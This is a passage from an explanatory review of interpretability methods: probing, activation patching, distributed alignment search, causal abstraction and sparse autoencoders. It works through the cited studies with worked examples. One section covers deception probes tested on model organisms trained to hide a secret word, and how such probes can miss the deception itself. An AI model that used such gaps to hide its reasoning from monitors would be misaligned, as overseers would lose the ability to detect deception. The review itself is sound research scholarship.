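In the basic experiment, a network was trained to output two features of its 32 binary inputs: an easy one, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained network got both right on every test example, and the features were equally important because both were direct outputs. Yet a linear regression on the easy feature's value explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while a regression on the hard feature's value explained only about 5%.

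The network did use both features. The researchers could flip its answer for one feature on every example, without changing its answer for the other, by adding the difference between the average "yes" and "no" activations for that feature. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a much smaller change to the activations.

An invented example shows how this imbalance misleads. Suppose a layer stores the easy feature as +3 or −3 on one axis and the hard feature as +1 or −1 on another. The next layer can read both perfectly from the signs. But the variance is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total. This affects several standard analyses:

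- Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Its first component here would show only the easy feature. In the trained network, keeping two components preserved the easy feature perfectly, while accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.
- A regression that knew only the easy feature would explain 90% of the variance. That looks like a nearly complete account of the layer, but it misses half of what the network computes.
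- Representational similarity analysis measures how alike the activations for each pair of inputs are, then checks whether the pattern is the same in another network. Inputs that differ in the easy feature are 6 apart, and inputs that differ only in the hard one are 2 apart, so the easy feature dominates the comparison. In the experiments, two networks that both computed hard features could look less like each other than like a network that computed only easy ones.

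Lampinen and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders may share the problem, because they are trained to minimize squared error. In the invented example, an autoencoder that dropped the hard feature would lose only a tenth of the variance.

One cause of the imbalance is that networks learn easy features first. Training the network on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several different ways. Take "exactly one of X and Y is 1", known as XOR. A network can get there through either of two pairs of intermediate results:

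| X, Y | (X or Y), (not both) | (X but not Y), (Y but not X) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The pair in the second column is the same for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it can't be used to tell which of the two the network received. The pair in the third column has the same problem with (0, 0) and (1, 1). Neither pair can be converted into the other, and a large network may use a mixture. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted the variance from every pattern of the four hard inputs. They could do this only because they knew which inputs to look at.

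Networks don't always represent the easiest features most strongly. Among image classifiers that had to report colour, texture and shape, ResNets, a common design, represented shape most strongly, although colour was the easiest to learn. In small transformers trained on bracket sequences, nesting depth was strongest in one part of the network and the type of the first bracket in another. The safer conclusion is that how strongly a feature is represented is a poor guide to its importance.

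### Probes on unfamiliar data

An advantage of supervised probes is that researchers who have labels for a weak feature can train a probe to detect it, however little variance the feature explains. But if two features are correlated in the training data, the probe may detect the stronger one instead.

Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training new classifiers on their network's activations, using a label that depended equally on the easy and the hard feature. They then gave the classifiers inputs where the two features disagreed. When both features had been weak predictors of the label in training, the classifiers relied on them about equally. The better the two features had predicted the label, the more the classifiers followed the easy one.

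This is one way a probe for truth could end up tracking how often people make a claim, if the model represents that more strongly than truth. The probe would then fail on popular misconceptions, which are among the cases where people would most want to use it.

Testing a probe for deception is harder still, because researchers need cases in which they know the model is deceiving. One solution is to use a "model organism", a model they have trained to behave in a certain way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests caution with these models. It examined 33 of them, including six trained to hide a secret word while giving hints about it, and compared their activations with those of the original models on the first five tokens of ordinary web text. The differences revealed what the training had been about, even though the text was unrelated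 to it. An AI agent that could see this information was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only question the models.

A probe that distinguishes a deceptive model organism from a normal model might be detecting the special training rather than the deception. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the trace of that training, but in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

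### The same output from different activations

In principle, a network could compute with a concept that no ordinary probe would find. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. In a simple version for addition, we hide the numbers 3 and 5 by adding a secret random number to each and keeping only the last two digits. If the secret numbers are 41 and 58, the results are 44 and 63. A computer given only these results can add them to get 107, and keeps 07. Anyone who has the secret numbers can subtract their sum, 99, from 7 and add 100 to the negative result, which gives 8. The computer has added 3 and 5 correctly, but nobody could work out either number from the values it handled.

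Fully homomorphic encryption extends this to any computation built from additions and multiplications. It is far too slow for most purposes, and there is no evidence that trained networks do anything like it. Still, it shows that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is absent.

Braun and colleagues prove a related result for networks with two layers and no nonlinear step, which compute y = W₂W₁x and have hidden activation h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activation to Qh but leaves the output the same. In the invented example above, Q could stretch the hard feature's axis ninefold, from ±1 to ±9, and the next layer would divide by nine to compensate. The hard feature would then account for 90% of the variance and the easy one for 10%, though the network's outputs would be unchanged.

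They describe every set of weights that solves a given task and show that the hidden activations can vary widely among them. In one solution, the hidden activations for a set of items form the outline of an elephant. They also altered a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits until its activations for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer for any training image. Networks that compute different things can also have similar activations.

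When Braun and colleagues moved a network gradually through equivalent solutions, a linear probe trained at the start soon became inaccurate, although the network's output had not changed. Researchers who keep using a probe after training the network further should therefore check that it still works.

The elephant layout was produced deliberately, though, while the digit network developed a sensible layout through ordinary training. Braun and colleagues give a possible reason. When small random errors affect the weights, the solutions that suffer least keep both the activations and the outgoing weights small, and in those solutions the similarities between activations depend only on the task. Requiring a solution to do well on new data or cope with noisy inputs does not have this effect. The proof shows that activations can have almost any layout, but the layout in a real network depends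 on what its training favours.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that ordinary training often favours a bad layout. They compare networks that draw a picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Each neuron has a value at every pixel, so its complete behaviour can also be displayed as a picture.

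One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used the standard method to train a second network of the same shape to reproduce the skull, and the two images look the same. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the bred network but only at the output of the trained one. The bred network also has separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one of its weights can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing a weight in the trained network produces meaningless distortions.

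Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. If concepts in a language model were fractured, a probe trained in one context might detect one version of a concept and miss the others.

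The trained network still looked disordered when the researchers combined its neurons differently, using principal component analysis, and when they changed its weights in random directions. This helps answer the objection that the network might look orderly in terms of directions even if its single neurons make no sense. A better objection is that the comparison is unusual. People had selected the bred images generation by generation, while the trained network only had to copy one finished picture, so nothing in its training rewarded it for being able to vary the skull. However, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) points to evidence that Picbreeder's networks adapt easily and can keep learning, which suggests that the internal difference has practical consequences.

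### From small networks to language models

The evidence that language models are fractured is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They conclude that it used different mechanisms for the two sums. But a single addition mechanism that is disrupted by animal words could produce the same errors, and behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the fracture inside the model could remain.

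*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found nearly the opposite in small transformers trained on sequences that combined several correlated sources. The researchers correctly predicted how many dimensions the networks would use and how they would divide those dimensions into separate parts. Early in training, the networks tended to keep the parts separate even when this made their predictions worse. The paper calls it plausible that larger models do the same. But the sequences were designed to have separable parts, and it is unclear how much of ordinary language has them.

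There is somewhat broader evidence that features differ in strength. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which simpler features tended to appear earlier in training and to matter more for the network's decisions, though complex ones still contributed. A researcher who looked only at the strongest features in such a network would find much of what matters, but not all of it. Language models may be similar, but nobody has a full list of the features that a large one uses, so the share that researchers miss is unknown. Interventions can confirm that a feature matters once someone has found it, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on using the same analyses, so the features those analyses overlook go untested.

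## Do interventions show what a representation does?

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds, so researchers test this with interventions such as activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate patching with a model that can complete sentences about where landmarks are. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location.

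The component may have passed on the landmark's name, the country, or the output word "Paris". To find out which, researchers need a hypothesis about the network's intermediate steps and a patch that should alter only one of them.

### Swapping one variable

Causal abstraction is a framework for stating and testing such hypotheses. The researcher writes a simple algorithm with intermediate variables and says which part of the network's activations corresponds to each variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the matching change to the activations.

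Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher hypothesizes that it first computes a + b, stores the result in a subspace of a layer's activations, and then adds c. A subspace is a line, a plane or a larger flat region through the origin, so the simplest case is a single direction. The researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6), which normally give 6 and 15. In an interchange intervention, the researcher then repeats the base run but replaces the content of the subspace with its content from the source run, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If the hypothesis is right, the network adds the 3 from the base input to the 9 (4 + 5) from the source run and outputs 12.

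An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because each number in this source is larger than its counterpart by 3. A subspace that held b + c would also produce 12, since 1 + 11 = 12. Another source, (2, 4, 8), separates the possibilities:

| What the subspace holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a + b | 12 | 9 |
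| a + c | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 14 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A score of 100% means the network behaved like the algorithm in every swap they tried.

### Learning which subspace to swap

Researchers rarely know in advance where a network stores a variable, and the variable may not line up with any single neuron. Suppose the layer in the example has two neurons, and the network stores a + b along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) and c along the perpendicular direction w = (−0.8, 0.6). Later layers read both values and add them. The base activation is 3u + 3w = (−0.6, 4.2), and the source activation is 9u + 6w = (0.6, 10.8). Copying only the first neuron from the source gives an output of 5.76, and copying only the second gives 15.24.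 Neither equals 12, the output expected under the hypothesis, so a researcher who patched single neurons would wrongly reject it.

To patch along a direction v of length one, we change the base activation only in that direction:

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

With v = u, this adds (9 − 3)u to the base activation. The result is (3, 9), and the output is 12.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such directions automatically by learning a rotation of the activation space. For each pair of inputs, it rotates both activations, swaps the first *k* coordinates, and rotates the result back. The hypothesized algorithm determines the correct output for each swap. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs match, while the network's weights stay fixed. In the basic version, the researcher chooses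 *k*. The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs not used in training.

Unlike a probe, DAS searches for a direction that changes the output when researchers intervene on it, so it ignores information that is present but has no effect. However, DAS is trained to produce the same result that researchers then treat as evidence. It can therefore select any direction that produces the right outputs, including one that the network does not normally use.

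### Patches through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network to show how this can go wrong. It takes a number x and computes three hidden values (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so it always equals x. The first hidden neuron is disconnected because its outgoing weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input. Only the third carries x to the output.

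Suppose we patch values from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch uses the difference between the two runs in the disconnected neuron to activate the dormant one. A researcher who saw only the outputs could conclude that this direction represents x, although in a normal run x affects the output only through the third neuron. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

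They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, on a task called indirect object identification. Given text such as "Mary and John went shopping. John gave milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". In an earlier circuit analysis, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. They found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8.

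Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal in two places, the neurons of that MLP and the residual stream just after layer 8. They patched between texts that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch would make the model prefer the wrong name. Their main measure was how much of the gap between the two names' logits the patch removed. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above that it leans towards the wrong name. They also removed from each direction the part that the next components cannot read:

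| What they patched | Logit gap removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing all of the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing a single direction within them removed nearly half the gap. Most of that effect depended on the unreadable part of the direction, as in the tiny network. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are unreadable and cannot affect anything later in the network. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction with an even stronger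 effect. An ordinary held-out test, using texts with new names, objects, places and sentence patterns, did not expose the problem.

The residual-stream direction did much better. It kept most of its effect without the unreadable part, and it was close to the direction to which the later heads are most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for two random directions. Everything that earlier layers compute at a position has to pass through the residual stream, so their signals can't bypass a patch there, although they can bypass an MLP.

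### Is the illusion an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Their technical objection is that the same test would also classify the correct direction in the tiny network as an illusion. They apply it to the third neuron, which everyone agrees carries x. When they remove the part of that neuron's direction that cannot affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

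That result depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length one would make the loss even larger, but rescaling changes the hidden values to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, so the patch loses nothing. Rescaling also eliminates the loss for the suspicious direction, because the network has a single output and only one direction, (0, 2, 1), can affect it. The network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

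Their objections to the GPT-2 results are stronger. The MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers, although the model normally gets 91.6% right, and they read this as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, it removes about half the gap between the two names without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three such shifts together could flip the answer. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that patching results can depend on the measure and on how researchers corrupt the input, and they treat this sensitivity as a general problem.

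Wu and colleagues reproduced the finding that the signal is in the residual stream, and used DAS to trace how it gets there. Interchange intervention accuracy was about 11% just before layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention block, and about 70% after the layer. No attention head in the layer scored above 0% by itself. The signal seems to depend on several heads together, which a search through single heads would have missed.

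The two groups also disagree about what makes a pathway real. Wu and colleagues think that finding a direction that works through a dormant pathway reveals part of the network's latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues admit that the labels are arbitrary in the tiny network, since rotating its hidden layer would make the suspicious direction the one that carries x. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components. The MLP direction is relevant to someone who wants to know every way to change the model's answer, but it is misleading as an explanation of how the model chooses "Mary" on ordinary text.

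The same issue affects attempts to locate facts. Some editing methods make a small change to an MLP's weights so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Other researchers had noticed that these edits also work in layers that do not appear to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues suggest this is because the edit can activate a dormant pathway, so its success does not show where the fact was stored. They also used DAS to find directions in GPT-2 XL that swapped one fact for another. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, and there may be many ways to do that.

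### Activations outside the natural range

A dormant pathway opens because the patch gives the network an activation that no input would have produced. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patches routinely create such activations. If a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that, with enough swaps, some will fall outside the natural range unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In the addition example, a + b and c would fill such a box if they varied independently. But if a large a + b always came with a large c, some swaps would create combinations that don't occur naturally.

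Grant and colleagues then measured the problem in three existing methods: patching along the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace. In each case, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural activations differ from one another. They add that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

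Some departures from natural activations do no harm. If later layers use only the sign of a value, changing it from 1 to 5 makes no difference, even if 5 never occurs naturally. Other departures do harm because they activate a hidden pathway that happens to give the expected output, or because they change the network's behaviour in situations the researcher did not test. Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. In the tiny network, both patches produced the correct output of 5, so either is adequate for predicting the output, but the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 would mislead someone who wanted to know which neuron carried the signal.

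Measuring how far a patched activation is from natural ones cannot settle this either. Natural activations in that network have the form (x, 0, x). The patch (1, 0, 5) is about 2.8 from the nearest natural activation and (3, 2, 1) is only about 2.4 away, although only the second patch uses the dormant neuron.

Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the training of DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this made patched activations differ less from natural ones without lowering accuracy. In small artificial tasks, a version that considered only the dimensions with a causal effect also improved results on unfamiliar interventions. They present the method as a first step, and it does not prove that the remaining differences are harmless.

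### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS looks for variables in flat subspaces, which assumes that the network stores them linearly. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and some concepts may lie along curves. Researchers can extend DAS by replacing its rotation with a more flexible map. The map must be reversible so that they can convert an activation into new coordinates, swap some of them, and convert the result back.

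Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on how complicated the map can be, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is endless, as with texts.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
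- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm on normal inputs.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable for language models, though they note that the second and third can fail.

The addition example roughly shows why the theorem holds. Each activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can assign the value of a + b to one new coordinate and everything else to the others. After a swap, the combination of coordinates belongs to no real input, so the map can send it to an activation that makes the later layers output 12. It can do the same for every other pair of inputs. The map itself then contains the answers, so the match is not evidence that the network ever computed a + b. A rotation can't be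 adjusted separately for each pair, because fixing what it does to a few activations determines what it does to all of them.

An exact match might exist but be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. In one task, the correct answer was yes if two pairs of items both matched or both didn't. With a linear map, whether the first pair matched was much harder to find in the third layer of a small trained network than in earlier layers, but this difference disappeared with a nonlinear map. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even in networks with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

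The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on the task with Mary and John. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Nonlinear maps matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size, although these models could not do the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because its last condition fails. On the task with pairs, however, the search failed for an algorithm that starts by copying the first item. The match stayed near 50%, probably because the maps were still too simple.

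### Restricted maps and harder tests

One defence is to allow only linear maps. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training. The most complicated map scored nearly 100% throughout, including before training, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, as one would expect if the linear map was detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so it may have supplied part of the solution itself.

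Restricting the search to linear maps can also miss variables that the network stores in other ways, but with more powerful maps, researchers may find variables that aren't there. The same problem came up in the debate about probes, and researchers can borrow one of the remedies from that debate by running an identical search on an untrained network.

Another defence is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had memorized details of its training examples instead of finding a general variable. The test inputs have to differ enough from the training inputs, because nonlinear maps did generalize to new examples that used familiar names. Even when the names change, part of an effect can persist and still come from a dormant pathway, as the MLP direction in GPT-2 shows.

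This problem can remain even when patched activations stay in the natural range. A sufficiently flexible map could in principle turn each swapped combination into an activation very close to that of an ordinary input with the desired answer. The patch would then look natural, but the map would still have determined the answer. Each safeguard covers a different failure, so a convincing study needs a restricted map, a demanding test on new inputs, a comparison with an untrained network, and a check that the patch works through components the network normally uses.

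### Several explanations for one network

Even without flexible maps, more than one explanation may fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every such explanation in networks small enough to search completely in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One of these networks computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They followed two strategies that researchers use on larger models. In the first, they looked for circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour by themselves. Many different circuits computed XOR without error. They could also assign logical operations such as AND and OR to a given circuit's neurons in several ways, all consistent with its activations. In the second, they started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate variables. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention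 accuracy of 100% in several places. They therefore could not determine from these tests which algorithm the network used or where it was.

A smaller, invented network shows how two accounts can both pass. It has inputs X and Y and two hidden neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(X + Y)

n₂ = ReLU(X + Y − 1)

The output is n₁ − 2n₂, and we count anything above one half as 1.

| X, Y | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
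| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One account is that n₁ is positive when at least one input is 1, n₂ is positive when both are, and the output step combines them into "at least one but not both". Swapping either neuron between any two runs gives the answer this account predicts. For instance, replacing n₂ in a run on (1, 1) with its value from (0, 1) gives 2 − 0 = 2, which counts as 1. Another account is that the two neurons together already hold the value of XOR, and the output step only reads it. Swapping both neurons together always gives the answer from the run that supplied their values. Both accounts therefore score 100%, although they differ on whether the hidden layer has finished the computation.

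Méloux and colleagues accept that a system can have several good explanations at different levels of detail, with one a coarser version of another, but they still found conflicting explanations when they held the level fixed. Their networks were tiny, so the results do not show how many rival explanations a language model has, only that one explanation's perfect score is no reason to stop looking for others. In a large model, researchers cannot list all the candidates, and they may never test the rivals of the first explanation that works.

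Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. A researcher could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or makes it possible to control it. One who wants a single explanation could adopt stricter criteria, or require several kinds of evidence to agree. Accepting any explanation that works is reasonable as long as the researcher uses it only for purposes that the tests covered. In the invented network, a researcher could use either account to replace the answer with another run's answer, but only the first to predict the effect of changing n₂ alone.

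## Do sparse autoencoders recover the features a model uses?

Unlike intervention methods, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require a hypothesis about the network's intermediate steps. But their training rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and neither guarantees that the latents match the model's features. Accurate reconstruction does little to identify the right directions, because many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same data. For instance, any two arrows in a plane that don't lie on one line can be combined to reach every point in it. Researchers have therefore tested whether adding sparsity is enough to recover the model's features.

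### The case for recovery

The first evidence for SAEs was that people could interpret their latents. Cunningham and colleagues found that their latents scored higher on automated interpretability than the model's own units. Bricken and colleagues described their latents as "effectively invisible in the neuron basis", meaning that nobody could have found them by examining neurons one at a time.

Changing a latent also tends to change the output in a way that fits the latent's description. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reviews several examples from Anthropic. In one, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The model normally recommended walking, but when they held a latent for transit infrastructure at five times its highest normal value, it recommended walking across the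 bridge. In another, raising a latent for neutrality and impartiality lowered the model's score on a test of social bias. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that partly suppressing latents gave more precise control over single concepts than working with the base model directly.

Ronge and colleagues tried to repeat Anthropic's main results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They could extract recognizable latents and steer with them, but the effects depended on the layer, steering strength and context. They also had trouble distinguishing latents with similar themes.

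These results make it implausible that latents are arbitrary. However, successful steering shows only that a direction can affect the output, and a good description is known to fit only the texts it was tested on. Neither shows what share of the model's features a dictionary contains, which researchers can measure only if they know the true features.

### Tests on artificial activations

Researchers know the true features if they generate artificial activations from directions they chose themselves. They can then check whether an SAE finds those directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with four types of SAE:

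- TopK keeps the *k* largest latents for each activation.
- BatchTopK sets a total for a batch of activations, so one activation can use more latents than another.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

Three of the four sparse autoencoders recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, did much better.

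In the artificial data, each feature is a direction and is active independently of the others. Korznikov and colleagues also matched the SAEs' settings to the data. Real features are often correlated, and the researchers argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder.

They checked this on a second set of artificial data, from *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026). Its features can be correlated and can form hierarchies, such as poodle, dog and animal, and a few are much more common than the rest. The table gives the share of variance each SAE explained and the average cosine similarity between the true directions and the closest learned ones, where 1 would be perfect:

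| Type | Variance explained, *k* = 20 | Similarity, *k* = 20 | Variance explained, *k* = 100 | Similarity, *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% | 0.64 | 95% | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 80% | 0.32 | 89% | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 84% | 0.44 | 89% | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 77% | 0.31 | 84% | 0.38 |

TopK at *k* = 20 and JumpReLU at *k* = 100 explained nearly the same share of the variance, but TopK's directions were clearly closer to the true ones. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction alone would have missed the difference.

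The percentage of features recovered depends heavily on the setup. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment with 128 artificial features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them at *k* = 20 but only 23.4% at *k* = 50. The 7–9% figure shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them, but because recovery varies so much, it is not an estimate of how many features SAEs recover from language models.

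Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails when features are directions by design is unlikely to succeed on real models, where features may not be directions. Passing the benchmark is weaker evidence about real models than failing it. The advantage TopK SAEs had on artificial data disappeared when Korznikov and colleagues moved to a real language model, where these SAEs did little better than partly random ones.

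### Partly random autoencoders

Without a list of true features, researchers judge SAEs on language models by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE could do well on these measures if random numbers replaced part of what it normally learns. They built three such baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the direction of every latent is random and stays fixed. Training adjusts only when each latent is active and how strongly.
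- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when a latent is active are random and fixed, while training adjusts the directions.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them on several measures. To measure interpretability, they had a language model predict from each latent's description which of 100 texts activated it. For probing, they picked the single latent whose activity differed most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trained a probe on that latent alone. To test editing, they copied latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The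 editing score averages how often the target fact changed and how often the other facts stayed the same.

The results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

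In its main comparison, the paper reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder, and neither baseline matched full training on both tasks. In 30 comparisons across layers, models and baselines, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

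In some settings, the editing test also barely distinguishes between SAEs. An edit that changed nothing would score zero on the target fact and perfectly on the others, for an average of about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and still scored 0.49, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.53.

The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A soft-frozen direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder can still learn a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 latents reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given true direction is practically zero, but a latent at 0.6 could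 still be useful. Their results with the limit raised from 0.8 to 0.95 are better evidence for their case. That limit allows a similarity of at most 0.31 to a perpendicular direction, yet the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

Interpretability scores depend only on when a latent is active, and an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn this because its encoder is trained. Freezing the encoder is a more revealing test, because random weights then determine when each latent is active. Only about 30% of latents in the frozen-encoder SAEs scored above 0.7, whereas fully trained latents averaged 0.90. The fully trained SAEs therefore clearly learned something about when their latents should be active.

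Korznikov and colleagues softened their conclusion between versions. The February 2026 abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that SAEs recovered only 9% of true features, described this as failing at their core task, and concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later abstract, for the machine learning conference ICML, reports low recovery for only three of the four types and concludes that current measures cannot confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The baseline scores are the same in both. The later conclusion fits the evidence better, because a test that a partly random SAE can nearly pass reveals little about what a fully trained SAE has learned.

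### Autoencoders on untrained models

We can also check the measures by training an ordinary SAE on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced all the weights with random numbers, matching the average and spread of each trained matrix. In others they kept the trained embeddings and randomized the rest, or used the model as it was before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word got a different vector each time it appeared.

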